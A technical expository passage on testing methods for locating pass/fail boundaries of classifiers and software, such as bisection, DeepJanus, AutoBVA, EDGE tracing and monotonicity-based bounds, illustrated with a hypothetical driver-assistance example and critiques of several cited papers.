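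Mimicry has no guarantee, although it may use up to 15,000 predictions per image. It outputs a single image with nearly balanced confidence scores. If the classifier mislabels that image, the starting image is a pass and the output is a fail, and bisection could then search between them. If the classifier still labels the output correctly, there may be no fail nearby, as with the spare distance that touches zero at 30 km/h.

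DeepJanus, a 2020 program by Riccio and Tonella, edits a description of the input. It describes a handwritten digit as a set of smooth curves and a road as a curve through a series of control points. Each mutation moves one of the points that define the shape, and the program rejects roads that cross themselves or leave a fixed square. The search favours pairs of inputs that are close to each other and different from the pairs already found. Closeness is Euclidean distance for digits and a weighted count of edits for roads.

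Each pair that DeepJanus keeps encloses a boundary point, but the distance between its two members depends on how well the search went. A tester could reduce that distance by bisecting between the two sets of control points, as long as the roads in between also obey the rules.

Riccio and Tonella's results suggest that the kind of edit affects what a tester can learn. They compared a digit classifier with 99.11 per cent accuracy and a poorly trained one with 84.34 per cent. The failing images that DeepJanus found were significantly further from a standard printed digit for the good classifier (10.60 on average) than for the poor one (10.33). With DLFuzz, an older tool that changes pixels directly, the averages were 9.89 and 9.98 respectively, and the difference was not significant. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing pixels rather than curves, because DLFuzz also does less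 to find varied images.

People recognised the original digit in 82 of 90 failing images from the poor classifier, but in only 69 of 90 from the good one. The other 21 may not be real failures. DeepJanus counts an edited 5 as a failure when the classifier stops calling it a 5, but if people no longer see a 5 either, the test is at fault. A path can run past the point where the right answer changes, and a "fail" at its far end is then little evidence about the system. For roads, Riccio and Tonella had an independent standard, the minimum curve radius in American highway guidelines. Only 1 of 142 failing roads met it for the well-trained driving system, compared with 56 of 229 for the poorly trained one.

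### Chains of edits between texts

Two words can't be blended, so a path between two texts has to be a chain of texts, each one edit away from the next. Suppose the driver can give the assistant written instructions, and the tester sends the car towards an obstacle at 30 km/h with a different instruction each time. The car should stop regardless of the instruction. For simplicity, suppose also that a given text gets the same label every time it is tested.

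The car stops when given the text "Take me home slowly, the road is wet", but not when given "Get me there quickly, the street is dry". The tester can turn the first text into the second by replacing five words, either from left to right or from right to left.

| Edits made | Left to right | Label | Right to left | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take me home slowly, the road is wet | pass | Take me home slowly, the road is wet | pass |
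| 1 | Get me home slowly, the road is wet | pass | Take me home slowly, the road is dry | pass |
| 2 | Get me there slowly, the road is wet | pass | Take me home slowly, the street is dry | pass |
| 3 | Get me there quickly, the road is wet | pass | Take me home quickly, the street is dry | fail |
| 4 | Get me there quickly, the street is wet | pass | Take me there quickly, the street is dry | fail |
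| 5 | Get me there quickly, the street is dry | fail | Get me there quickly, the street is dry | fail |

If the tester makes the edits from left to right, the car starts hitting the obstacle when "dry" replaces "wet". If the tester works from right to left, it starts when "quickly" replaces "slowly". Both findings are correct, because in this example the assistant brakes too late whenever the instruction contains both "quickly" and "dry", so the label changes when the second of these words is added. The five edits can be made in 120 orders. The label changes at "dry" in 60 of them and at "quickly" in the other 60.

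The example works because every text in the table is a proper sentence. If the tester had changed one letter at a time, the chain from "wet" to "dry" would have passed through strings such as "det" and "drt". If the permitted inputs are English sentences, texts containing these misspellings are outside the domain, and the label might change at one of them.

With texts, the choice of edit also determines which inputs are neighbours, and therefore which pairs can count as a boundary. "Wet" and "dry" are one step apart if each edit changes a word, and three if each edit changes a letter. Neither count measures difference in meaning. Adding the word "not" is a single word edit that can reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase may need ten edits.

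### Searching for close pairs in software

Software testers face the same choice of distance, usually with programs that have many possible outputs instead of a pass and a fail. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, proposed a measure modelled on the derivative in calculus. For two inputs a and b of a program P, it is

(distance between the outputs P(a) and P(b)) ÷ (distance between a and b).

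A high value means that a small change in input causes a large change in output. For a pass/fail classifier, the output distance can be set to 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they agree. The measure is then 1 divided by the width of the bracket, so searching for high values means searching for narrow brackets.

In 2020, Dobslaw and colleagues introduced boundary value exploration, which uses such distances to look for boundaries when a program's specification is incomplete or missing. In *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022), Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto automated the search in a tool called AutoBVA and tried it on four programs. One of them, bytecount, turns a number of bytes into readable text, so that 2099 becomes "2.1 kB".

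In examples from Dobslaw and colleagues, the ranking of two input pairs depends on how the distance between outputs is measured. The inputs 9 and 10 give "9B" and "10B", and the inputs 999949999 and 999950000 give "999.9 MB" and "1.0 GB". If the distance is the difference in text length, the first pair scores 1 and the second 2. If it is based on which characters the outputs share, the first pair scores 0.75 and the second 0.63. Dobslaw and colleagues accept that testers may reasonably prefer different pairs.

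One of AutoBVA's two search methods starts from a sampled input and takes larger and larger steps in one direction until the output changes by enough, then uses binary search to narrow the gap to two neighbouring inputs. Part of the guarantee for pass/fail chains also holds for programs with many outputs. If the two ends have different outputs, the midpoint can't match both, so one half always has different outputs at its ends, and repeated halving leads to neighbours that differ. This guarantee is weak for a program like bytecount, where 9 and 10 give different outputs simply because the program prints the number it receives. AutoBVA therefore needs a score as well as a search, and its creators call its outputs "candidates" for the same reason.

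AutoBVA sorts candidates by whether each side gives a normal output or an error. For bytecount, two consecutive very large inputs gave "1000.0 EB" and an error, because the program had no more letters for its units. The dates 28 and 29 February 2021 also give a normal output and an error, but that error is correct because 2021 was not a leap year. Someone who knows what the program should do still has to tell the two cases apart.

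Language models can also generate test inputs. *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment on eight programs, in which 50 boundary inputs from a GPT model were better at detecting faults than those from the other methods in only two programs. A language model's suggestion alone guarantees nothing, but once the tester has run two suggested inputs and one has passed and the other failed, the pair is as good as one from any other source.

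### What a close pair explains

When a pass and a fail differ by one edit, that edit flips the verdict if everything else stays the same, but it may not fully explain the failure. In the instruction example, a tester who had only worked from left to right might report that the assistant fails because the road is dry. But the assistant stops for "Take me home slowly, the road is dry". The word "dry" matters only when "quickly" is also there, and the tester can't learn that from one pair.

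Akbarova and colleagues tested how well the language model GPT-4.1 explains such pairs. They gave it twenty pairs of inputs and outputs from four functions, including bytecount, and limited each explanation to 150 characters. Fifteen pairs came from SETBVE, a later search tool in the same line of work as AutoBVA. The other five, for an e-mail checker, came from a ChatGPT-assisted prompt. Twenty-seven software professionals, who didn't know that a model had written the explanations, rated them for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness. Of all ratings, 63.5 per cent were positive and 17 per cent negative.

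GPT-4.1 gave a plainly false explanation for two dates in the years 199 and 200, claiming that the year in the output grew from three digits to four. The raters could see that both outputs, "0199-08-05" and "0200-08-05", had four-digit years. Nothing happens between these years except that the digits roll over, so the model made up a reason. The raters still gave the explanation a median correctness rating of 3 out of 5, the neutral answer. They saw no source code, so their scores measure how convincing an explanation was, not whether it was correct.

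A pair also gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Editing from left to right shows that some failing instruction is at most five edits from the original, and editing from right to left lowers the bound to three. The true distance is two, because replacing only "slowly" and "wet" is enough. Neither search finds this, since neither order makes those two edits first. Proving that no shorter change exists takes a different kind of method, one that gives a lower bound.

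Trying many paths helps, but it may still miss the nearest boundary point by a wide margin. On artificial data with 20 features and a small neural network, the counterfactuals that Sin and Toutounchian found with SSBA were on average 2.195 from the original point, compared with 0.890 for those found with Alibi, which follows the slope of the model's score. SSBA searches only along segments between existing records, and in 20 dimensions the shortest way to the boundary rarely lies along one of them. If a patient is told that SSBA's answer is the smallest change that would alter the classifier's decision, that figure may therefore be more than double the true one.

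Sin and Toutounchian hope to turn these counterfactuals into treatment plans, with a language model suggesting what the patient should do. But a pair can only show what changes the model's diagnosis, not what would make the patient healthier. Lowering the recorded cholesterol might flip the diagnosis even if lowering the patient's actual cholesterol wouldn't help, because the model may be using cholesterol only as a sign of something else.

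Several pairs around the same input can show which way the boundary runs. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds small random changes to an input, pushes each resulting point across the boundary with an adversarial attack (a search for a small change that alters the prediction), and then pushes it back. The last two points of each run form a close pair. A simple linear model fitted to all the pairs estimates how much each feature affects the prediction near that part of the boundary. In tests on six datasets with three kinds of neural network, the linear model matched the original model's behaviour better than the competing methods did in 16 of 18 combinations. The method assumes access to the original model's prediction probabilities. It gives no bound on the linear model's error, which may be large where the boundary bends sharply between the pairs.

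## Tracing a whole boundary from one bracket

When speed is the only variable, the boundary is usually a few points, and bisection finds one of them. With a second variable, the boundary is usually a curve, and one bracket locates only one point on it. The EDGE algorithm of Goutham and colleagues follows the curve from that point.

Suppose the tester varies both speed and fog density, and counts one percentage point of fog as the same distance as 1 km/h. In clear air the assistant stops the car at speeds up to 40.3 km/h. The limit falls by 0.2 km/h for every percentage point of fog, so in the densest fog it is 20.3 km/h. The boundary is a straight line about 102 units long. The tester doesn't know the boundary's position or shape, and sets ε to 1.

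### The steps of the walk

The tester first bisects the speed range at 50 per cent fog, where the limit is 30.3 km/h. After seven queries, the bracket runs from a pass at 30 km/h to a fail at 30.5 km/h.

EDGE then queries a point at distance ε from both ends of the bracket. There are two such points, one on each side, and EDGE always picks the one on the left when facing from the pass to the fail. (Always picking the one on the right would work equally well.) The new point replaces the end with the same label, and the step repeats with the new bracket.

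| Query | Speed (km/h) | Fog (%) | Label | Other end of the new bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.25 | 50.97 | fail | pass at 30.00 km/h, 50.00% |
| 2 | 29.29 | 50.70 | pass | fail at 30.25 km/h, 50.97% |
| 3 | 29.54 | 51.67 | pass | fail at 30.25 km/h, 50.97% |
| 4 | 30.50 | 51.94 | fail | pass at 29.54 km/h, 51.67% |

After four queries the bracket has moved almost two percentage points towards denser fog and still has the boundary between its ends.

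Every point that the main walk queries lies within ε of the boundary, however irregular the classifier is. Each new point is at distance ε from two old points, one that passes and one that fails, so it forms a bracket exactly ε wide with whichever has the opposite label. By the enclosure theorem, the segment between the bracket's ends contains a boundary point, so both ends are within ε of the boundary. The segment has to stay inside the permitted inputs, which it does when these form a rectangle.

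### Why the walk returns to its start

After the first step, the two ends of the bracket and the next point form an equilateral triangle with sides of length ε. The rule about left and right puts each new point on the opposite side of the bracket from the point EDGE just dropped. Each triangle therefore shares a side with the previous one, and they all fit into one regular grid that covers the plane. Only the first triangle does not fit, because the bracket from bisection is shorter than ε (0.5 in the example).

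A side of a triangle is mixed if one end passes and the other fails. If all three corners have the same label, the triangle has no mixed sides. Otherwise the labels split two to one, and it has exactly two. The walk enters a triangle through one mixed side and leaves through the other, so it never reaches a dead end.

The walk can't get stuck in a loop that misses its starting triangle either. If the first triangle it revisited were a different one, it would have to enter through one of that triangle's two mixed sides. Those sides lead only to the triangles that came before and after it on the first visit, so the walk would already have returned to one of them, which contradicts this being the first revisit. A bounded domain contains finitely many triangles, so the walk either returns to its start or reaches the edge of the domain. The argument requires every grid point to get the same label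 each time the tester queries it.

EDGE is meant to stop when a new point comes within ε of one of the two points where the walk began. The rule that Goutham and colleagues print also requires at least two points in each of the lists of passes and fails, presumably to prevent the walk from stopping at once. This requirement doesn't prevent an early stop. As long as the list of fails contains only the first fail, that point remains one end of the bracket, and every new point is exactly ε away from it. The same goes for the first pass. The printed rule is therefore satisfied as soon as both lists have two points, which in the example happens at the second query. The published results involve hundreds of queries, so the program behind them must have used a different rule. A safe rule is to stop when the walk returns to exactly the two points that form its first grid side.

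### Sperner's lemma and older walking methods

Counting mixed sides is also the main step in a well-known proof of Sperner's lemma, a result from the 1920s. The lemma concerns a large triangle divided into small ones that meet edge to edge, with every corner point coloured red, blue or green. If the large triangle's three corners have different colours, and the points along each of its sides use only the two colours at that side's ends, then an odd number of the small triangles have all three colours, so there is at least one.

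To prove it, treat every red–blue side of a small triangle as a door. A small triangle with all three colours has one door, and any other has two or none. The colour changes an odd number of times along the large triangle's red–blue side, just as the label does in a bracket of speeds, so the large triangle has an odd number of doors to the outside. Someone who enters by one of them and keeps walking through new doors ends either in a three-coloured triangle or back outside through another door. Each walk that goes back outside uses two outer doors, and the number of outer doors is odd, so at least one walk ends in a three-coloured triangle.

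With only two labels, every path is like EDGE's, but with a third label a path can also end. Suppose the tester records whether the car stops in time, hits the obstacle at under 10 km/h, or hits it faster. A walk between "stops" and "slow impact" may end at a triangle with all three labels, near a place where the three regions meet. The tester can then follow the other two boundaries from there. Goutham and colleagues suggest splitting several labels into separate two-label problems, but a walk on a grid can handle them directly.

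Mathematicians including Eugene Allgower and Kurt Georg developed methods of this kind decades before EDGE, mostly to solve systems of equations. These methods move from one simplex to the next through a shared face. A simplex is a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three, and the corresponding shape with d + 1 corners in d dimensions. EDGE mainly adds the setting, in which the method starts from a bracket found by bisection and uses only labels.

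Robotics researchers still use simplex walking. *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (2026) traces surfaces on which a function equals zero by moving between neighbouring simplices that the surface crosses, which avoids building a grid over the whole space. *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (2024) uses tracing to help prove that a robot cannot get from one position to another. It stores each simplex as the whole-number coordinates of one corner and a short code for the positions of the others. EDGE would benefit from similar whole-number coordinates. It calculates each new point from the last two, so rounding errors can build up over a long walk. With whole-number coordinates, it could detect exactly when it had returned to its first side.

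### What the tests found

The walk makes one query per triangle, so the number of queries is roughly the number of triangles the boundary enters. The grid's lines run in three directions, and a straight boundary enters a new triangle each time it crosses one of them. It enters between 2 and 2.3 new triangles per length ε, depending on its direction, with an average of about 2.2. A boundary 102 units long therefore takes about 220 queries when ε is 1, while a square grid with the same spacing takes 65 × 101 = 6,565.

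Goutham and colleagues tested EDGE on three common test functions for optimisation programs, turning each into a classifier by choosing a threshold. For the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², an input passes if the value is below 100. They compared EDGE with a square grid of spacing ε and with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for fitting a dividing curve to labelled points. The SVM started from 100 random points, then repeatedly chose about 30 more along its predicted boundary until it had used as many queries as EDGE.

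They measured accuracy by average surface distance, which is the sum of two averages, one for the passing points a method finds and one for the failing points. Each average includes the distance from every sampled point to the true boundary and the distance from points all along the true boundary to the nearest sample. Because of the second set of distances, a method can't score well by sampling only one short stretch of the boundary very closely.

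| Function | ε | Queries, EDGE and SVM | Queries, grid | Distance, EDGE | Distance, grid | Distance, SVM (mean of 30 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 0.1 | 973 | 14,641 | 0.103 | 0.112 | 0.845 |
| Rosenbrock | 0.05 | 1,948 | 58,081 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.600 |
| Goldstein–Price | 0.1 | 1,101 | 23,711 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.661 |
| Goldstein–Price | 0.05 | 2,262 | 94,221 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.530 |
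| Beale | 0.1 | 909 | 17,061 | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.515 |
| Beale | 0.05 | 1,903 | 67,721 | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.374 |

Halving ε roughly doubles EDGE's queries and quadruples the grid's, as expected for a curve in a plane. The estimate of 2.2 queries per ε of boundary length is also close to the measured count. The Rosenbrock boundary is about 43 units long inside the test square, which gives about 950 queries at ε = 0.1, and EDGE used 973.

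EDGE approximates the boundary better than the SVM in every row. Although the paper's abstract claims that it also does better than the grid, it does so in only one row of six and is slightly worse in the others. Its advantage over the grid is that it reaches nearly the same accuracy with 1/42 to 1/15 as many queries.

EDGE was also much faster than the SVM. For the Rosenbrock function at ε = 0.1, it took 0.08 seconds and the SVM took 44.7. But labels here take almost no time to calculate. If each label required a ten-minute simulation, 973 queries would take almost a week with either method, and the SVM's extra 45 seconds wouldn't matter.

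The remaining test uses an electricity grid with five nodes, where one renewable source supplies 0 to 10 megawatts and another supplies 0 to 7. A combination of these two outputs passes if some setting of the other generators meets all demand without overloading a line. Goutham and colleagues already knew a passing combination from the grid's normal operation, and they found a failing one at the first corner they tried in the rectangle of possible outputs. EDGE then traced the boundary with 282 points at ε = 0.1 megawatts and 2,866 at ε = 0.01.

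All of these boundaries are well behaved. The three functions are polynomials, whose level curves are smooth almost everywhere, and the electricity problem is linear, so its boundary is a polygon. None of the classifiers is a trained AI system. The proof about brackets still applies to a trained system as long as its labels are stable, but these tests provide no evidence that its boundary would be a curve that a walk can follow from end to end.

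### Islands

Suppose the assistant again fails between 20 and 24 km/h, where it switches from camera to radar, but only when fog density is between 30 and 40 per cent. These failures form an island surrounded by passes. A walk along the main boundary never comes near the island because the two boundaries don't touch. The island is 4 km/h wide and ε is 1, so the resolution is already fine enough, and no smaller ε would help.

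A grid with a spacing of 1 would find this island but could miss others. A disc fits between the points of a square grid if its diameter is less than about 1.4 times the spacing, so a grid with spacing ε can miss an island slightly wider than ε. Goutham and colleagues say the grid spans the entire boundary, which is true only if there are no islands this small.

The two methods work well together. A grid with a spacing of 4 units takes 17 × 26 = 442 queries and has at least one point in any island that contains a 4-by-4 square. The tester can then trace the boundary of every region the grid hits. Tracing takes about 220 queries for the main boundary and about 60 for the island, so the total is under 800, including a few for bisection, compared with 6,565 for the fine grid. The guarantee still covers only islands large enough to contain a 4-by-4 square.

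### Narrow necks

A rule that stops the walk whenever it comes within 1 unit of its starting point can leave part of the boundary untraced. For example, the island could consist of two round patches of failures, each 10 units across, joined by a strip 1.2 units wide, with the first bracket on the strip's upper edge. The walk follows the strip to one patch, goes around it and comes back along the lower edge. There it can pass within 1 unit of its starting point, and the rule then stops it before it reaches the other patch.

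Stopping only when the walk returns to its first grid side solves this problem. Grid sides are ε long, so none can reach across a strip wider than ε, and the walk has to continue along the lower edge to the other patch. If the strip is narrower than ε, the walk may step from one edge to the other without a query landing inside the strip. It then closes its loop around one patch, and no stopping rule can make it reach the other.

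The Goldstein–Price function, one of the paper's own test functions, has a neck like this at a level of 100. The passing region consists of two lobes joined by a link only about 0.016 wide, so a walk with ε = 0.05 would usually trace one lobe and miss the other. Goutham and colleagues give 100 as the level they used, but this is probably a mistake. The whole boundary at that level is less than ten units long and would take about 200 queries at ε = 0.1, far fewer than the 1,101 they report. The level of 300,000 that they give for the Beale function fits the Goldstein–Price results much better, so they seem to have swapped the two levels. At 300,000 the Goldstein–Price boundary is a single closed curve without a neck, and a walk can follow all of it.

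Goutham and colleagues call EDGE "function-agnostic" and say it can be applied to any black-box function, though a later wording of the paper assumes a continuous boundary. Continuity isn't needed for a single bracket, and it isn't enough to guarantee that EDGE spans the entire boundary. The main boundary and the outline of the camera-to-radar island are both continuous, but a walk along one doesn't find the other. To span the entire boundary, EDGE needs it to be one connected curve, with no part of either region narrower than about ε. A tester who sees only labels can't check either condition, and a boundary with detail at every scale violates the width condition for every ε.

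### Points along the edge of the domain

In the fog example, the boundary runs from 40.3 km/h in clear air to 20.3 km/h in the densest fog, where it ends at the edge of the permitted inputs, so it is not a closed curve. When the next point would fall outside the permitted inputs, EDGE walks along their edge in steps of ε, on the passing side, until it meets a failing point. The last passing point and this failing point form a new bracket, and the main walk resumes.

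Here that means going from 20.3 km/h down to 0 in the densest fog, then through all fog densities at 0 km/h, then up to 40.3 km/h in clear air. This detour is about 160 units long and takes about 160 queries, compared with about 220 for the boundary itself. About 100 of the detour's queries test whether a stationary car hits an obstacle. At 50 per cent fog, the stationary car is almost 30 units from the boundary, although ε is 1.

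Goutham and colleagues nevertheless describe both kinds of walk as 100 per cent efficient, because every queried point goes into one of the two lists, which they define as containing only points within ε of the boundary. Points on the edge of the domain aren't always that close, even in their Rosenbrock test. At the top of the test square, where y is 10, inputs pass for x between about 3.00 and 3.31. A walk across that gap with ε = 0.05 collects passing points about 0.15 from the boundary, three times the permitted distance. These points are too few to affect the averages in the table much. A user who needs the guarantee for every point can get it by removing the points collected along the edge, except for the two that form the new bracket.

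The proof that the walk returns to its start is also affected, because the bracket found on the edge usually doesn't line up with the old grid. One remedy is to keep the original grid and count every point outside the domain as a fail without running it. The walk then follows the inside of the edge automatically, and the tester afterwards discards every bracket with an end outside. This doesn't save the queries on the stationary car, but the tester can save them by going back to the first bracket when the walk reaches the edge and tracing in the opposite direction. The tester then misses any second boundary curve that begins elsewhere on the edge, which the detour might have found.

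### The cost of more variables

The EDGE paper leaves higher dimensions to future work. With a third variable, such as the obstacle's position across the lane, the boundary is usually a surface, which a single path can't cover. The triangles become tetrahedra. A tetrahedron with one pass and three fails has three mixed faces, and one with two of each has four, so a program that enters through one mixed face has two or three ways out. It has to keep a list of the mixed faces it hasn't crossed and work through them all. *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* expands the boundary from such a list, and several processors can share the work.

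But the number of queries grows quickly with the number of variables. A bracket of width ε accounts for a patch of boundary about ε across. In a d-dimensional cube with sides of length L, a flat boundary contains about (L/ε)^(d−1) such patches, and a method needs at least roughly that many queries to come within ε of all of them. With L/ε = 20, this is 20 queries for two variables, 400 for three and about 5 × 10¹¹ for ten. At one simulation per second, the ten-variable case would take about 16,000 years. A full grid would take 20 times as long, since tracing reduces the exponent by only one.

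Tracing can take polynomial time when the traced object has a fixed low dimension, such as a curve in a space of 50 dimensions. *Simplicial subdivision of simplices of arbitrary dimension in spaces of constant curvature* (2026) cites a method by Boissonnat, Kachanovich and Wintraecken that runs "in time polynomial in d", according to the title of their paper. But a pass/fail boundary normally has only one dimension fewer than the space around it, so the exponential growth remains.

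In practice, testers can choose two variables, fix the rest and trace the boundary in that slice. The result holds only for that slice, so a trace over speed and fog with a stationary van as the obstacle doesn't show where the boundary lies when the obstacle is a cyclist.

If the difficulty comes from a small ε and not from the number of variables, a coarse walk followed by bisection takes far fewer queries than a fine walk. Goutham and colleagues mention a similar idea as future work. In the fog example, a walk with ε = 0.01 takes about 22,000 queries. A walk with ε = 1 takes about 220, and halving each bracket seven times brings the total to roughly 1,800 and leaves every bracket less than 0.01 wide. But neighbouring brackets are then about half a unit apart, and the tester has to assume that nothing unusual happens to the boundary in those gaps.

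### Boundaries between the actions of a policy

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, September 2026) makes assumptions of this kind explicit for systems that choose among several actions. A Markov decision process models a series of decisions in which each action brings a reward and changes the situation, partly by chance. A policy assigns an action to every situation. For the assistant, the situation could be its speed and distance from the obstacle, and the actions could be coasting, braking gently and braking hard. The boundaries are where the chosen action changes, and Pokou's method gets only the chosen action from the policy.

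Pokou considers threshold policies. As one variable increases, the policy switches from each action to the next at a single point, which may depend on the other variables. The method represents each boundary by its position on up to 240 lines across the plane, and finds each position by bracketing the switch and bisecting at most 22 times. On any one line, this is the same as searching for a single speed limit, except that the single limit is now an assumption of the theory. If there is only one switch between two actions, one bracket also determines the label everywhere else on the line, which bisection can't do without this assumption.

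Pokou tested the method on artificial policies with smooth boundaries in a square with sides of length 2, and compared it with queries at random points. He measured error by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point on either the true or the estimated boundary to the nearest point on the other. This is stricter than average surface distance because one badly wrong stretch can make it large. With a nominal budget of 1,000 queries, the error was 0.008 for bisection and 0.219 for random points. With 100,000 queries, it was 0.00006 for bisection and 0.015 for random points. From 200 queries upwards, the errors for bisection are close to powers of one half (0.031, 0.016, 0.008, 0.004), as repeated halving should produce.

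The nominal budget can differ from the number of queries made. Another of Pokou's tables lists about 22,000 queries for what appears to be the run with a budget of 100,000. If random sampling used its full budget, the comparison at that budget understates the advantage of bisection.

Pokou also ran the method on policies without this structure. The reconstructed policy then chose the wrong action in 18.6 per cent of situations, compared with 0.004 per cent for the smooth policies, after almost the same number of queries. Bisection still finds real changes of action on such a policy, but the method can't infer the rest of the plane from them, because a switch on one line no longer shows where the next line switches or how many times.

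The paper claims more broadly that the number of queries depends on the complexity of the boundary, not on the number of possible situations. Pokou proves that a bound of this form exists but doesn't say how large it is. The proposed measure of complexity counts the pairs of actions whose regions touch. A pass/fail boundary has one such pair in both two and ten dimensions, but when L/ε is 20, the number of patches to be located rises from 20 to 5 × 10¹¹. The measure therefore can't be used to predict how many more queries an extra variable will require. The boundary-finding experiments don't show this either, because they were all in two dimensions.

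## Showing that a region contains no boundary

Bisection and tracing can guarantee that a region contains a boundary. To set the assistant's top speed, the engineer needs a guarantee that a region contains no boundary, and such a guarantee always depends on some further fact about the classifier.

### Why passes alone are never enough

Without assumptions about how an assistant behaves at untested speeds, a finite number of passes can't show that it never fails. If an assistant passes at every tested speed, a second assistant could behave the same way except that it fails at every speed within r of some untested speed z, where r is smaller than the distance from z to the nearest tested speed. Both assistants pass at every tested speed. Choosing each speed based on earlier labels doesn't help, because identical labels lead to identical choices. Any rule that declares the first assistant free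 of failures therefore wrongly declares the same of the second.

The argument works in any number of dimensions, with a small ball in place of the stretch of speeds. It also works if the score is continuous, because the second assistant's spare distance can dip below zero and recover within the ball without jumping. So assuming continuity isn't enough, and the tester needs an assumption that rules out the second assistant.

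The exception is a domain small enough to test completely. If speed is measured in tenths of a km/h, 641 runs cover every input. Adding fog in whole percentage points raises the number to 64,741, which a fast simulator could run. But there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, which is too many to test.

### What monotonicity settles

For the assistant, monotonicity means that if it stops at one speed, it stops at every lower speed. One pass at 40 km/h then shows that it passes at every speed from 0 to 40, and one fail at 44 shows that it fails at every speed from 44 to 64. This assumption still allows the score to jump. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies the same assumption to braking for an obstacle and proposes testing a decreasing series of speeds instead of every possible speed.

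With fog as a second variable, the assumption is that neither a lower speed nor thinner fog ever makes the result worse. Both variables run from 0 to 1, where 1 means 64 km/h or the densest fog. Suppose the limit for a new version of the assistant is 52 km/h in clear air and falls by 0.3 km/h for every percentage point of fog. The tester, who doesn't know this, makes four queries.

| Query (speed, fog) | Label | Newly settled | Still undecided |
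|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | pass | 25% | 75% |
| (0.75, 0.75) | fail | 6.25% | 68.75% |
| (0.25, 0.75) | pass | 6.25% | 62.5% |
| (0.75, 0.25) | fail | 12.5% | 50% |

The pass at (0.5, 0.5) settles the square of inputs that are no faster and no foggier, and the fail at (0.75, 0.75) settles the square of inputs that are at least as fast and as foggy. The remaining 68.75 per cent is undecided and includes mixed cases such as slow driving in dense fog. If the tester had kept bisecting the diagonal between these two points, the undecided share would never have fallen below about 49 per cent. The last two queries bring it close to that figure because they are off the diagonal.

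*Time-Series Learning using Monotonic Logical Properties* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a systematic way to continue. The tester bisects the diagonal of the whole square to find where it crosses the boundary. Everything below and to the left of the crossing passes, and everything above and to the right fails. Two boxes remain undecided, and the tester repeats the procedure in each. If the crossing is a fraction c of the way along the diagonal, the two boxes together cover 2c(1 − c) of the area, which is at most half. Each round therefore at least halves the undecided area, apart from the narrow bracket that bisection leaves. The paper's convergence proof incorrectly states that the longest side of the boxes halves each time; a crossing at c = 0.9 leaves a box with a side 0.9 times as long as before.

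Verimag's *ParetoLib* is a free Python library that extends binary search to any number of variables. It is based on Oded Maler's 2017 work on learning monotone partitions. The method gets harder to use as variables are added. In d dimensions, one round of diagonal bisection leaves 2ᵈ − 2 boxes undecided, which is 6 for three variables and 1,022 for ten. With ten variables, a round may settle as little as 1/512 of the volume.

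In two dimensions, a simple walk also works well. It covers the square with a grid of 100 by 100 cells and starts at the lowest speed in the densest fog. After a pass it moves one step faster, and after a fail it moves one step towards clearer air. The walk needs at most 201 queries to determine the label of every grid point, and it leaves at most 199 of the 10,000 cells undecided. EDGE needed about as many queries to trace the boundary in the earlier fog example, but the walk proves the label of 98 per cent of all inputs. This difference is due entirely to the assumption, which excludes islands.

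### Certain bounds on a failure probability

Reliability engineers use monotonicity to bound the probability of failure. If speeds and fog densities in use were spread evenly over the square, the first two queries above would prove that the assistant's failure probability is between 6.25 and 75 per cent. *Accelerated Monte Carlo estimation of exceedance probabilities under monotonicity constraints* (Bousquet, 2010) sets out the theory and allows the score to be discontinuous. Its method draws further queries at random from the undecided region, so every label settles more of it. Beyond four or five variables, calculating the settled volume exactly takes too much computation, and Bousquet recommends estimating it by random sampling. *Dynamic bounds coupled with Monte Carlo simulations* (Rajabalinejad, Meester and colleagues) similarly updates strict bounds during ordinary random sampling to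 reduce the number of simulations.

In an early industrial example from the French electricity company EDF, De Rocquigny, Barhoumi and colleagues (2007, *Robustesse de l'estimation de fiabilité d'une structure*) studied whether a nuclear reactor vessel would begin to fracture after a loss of coolant. Their simplified model had three uncertain quantities: the toughness of the steel, the height of a defect and the defect's distance from the vessel's inner lining. With 1,700 runs of the model, they proved that the probability of failure, given such an accident, was between 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 6.9 × 10⁻⁵. Ordinary random sampling would have needed more than ten million runs for a reasonable estimate. A standard approximation that replaces the boundary with a flat surface took only 57 runs and gave 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, but its error had no known limit.

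The bounds are certain only if the model is monotone, which was hard to prove even for a defect in steel. A taller defect increases the stress at its tip, but it also puts the tip further from the cold inner surface, in warmer, tougher steel. De Rocquigny and colleagues found numerically that the increase in stress outweighs the increase in toughness except far from failure, and judged those exceptions harmless. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but it makes the guarantee depend on a numerical study as well as on the proof.

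### When monotonicity holds

No finite number of runs can prove monotonicity, for the same reason that passes can't prove the absence of failures. Two runs are enough to disprove it if one fails at an input that is no harder in any variable than an input where the other passes. A tester who relies on monotonicity also has no reason to test inputs whose results it already implies, so a violation there, such as a failing zone at low speed, stays hidden unless the tester does extra runs to look for it.

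Sometimes monotonicity follows from the wording of the test. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues analyse recorded car speeds with statements such as "after time τ, the speed stays below h". Raising h can't make a true statement false, and raising τ can't either, because it leaves fewer moments to check. *Learning Pareto Front From Membership Queries* also uses statements of this kind, written in a formal language for describing signals. For a recorded run of the assistant, lowering the required gap to the obstacle from 2 m to 1 m can't turn a pass into a fail, but we can't infer from this what the assistant would do at another speed.

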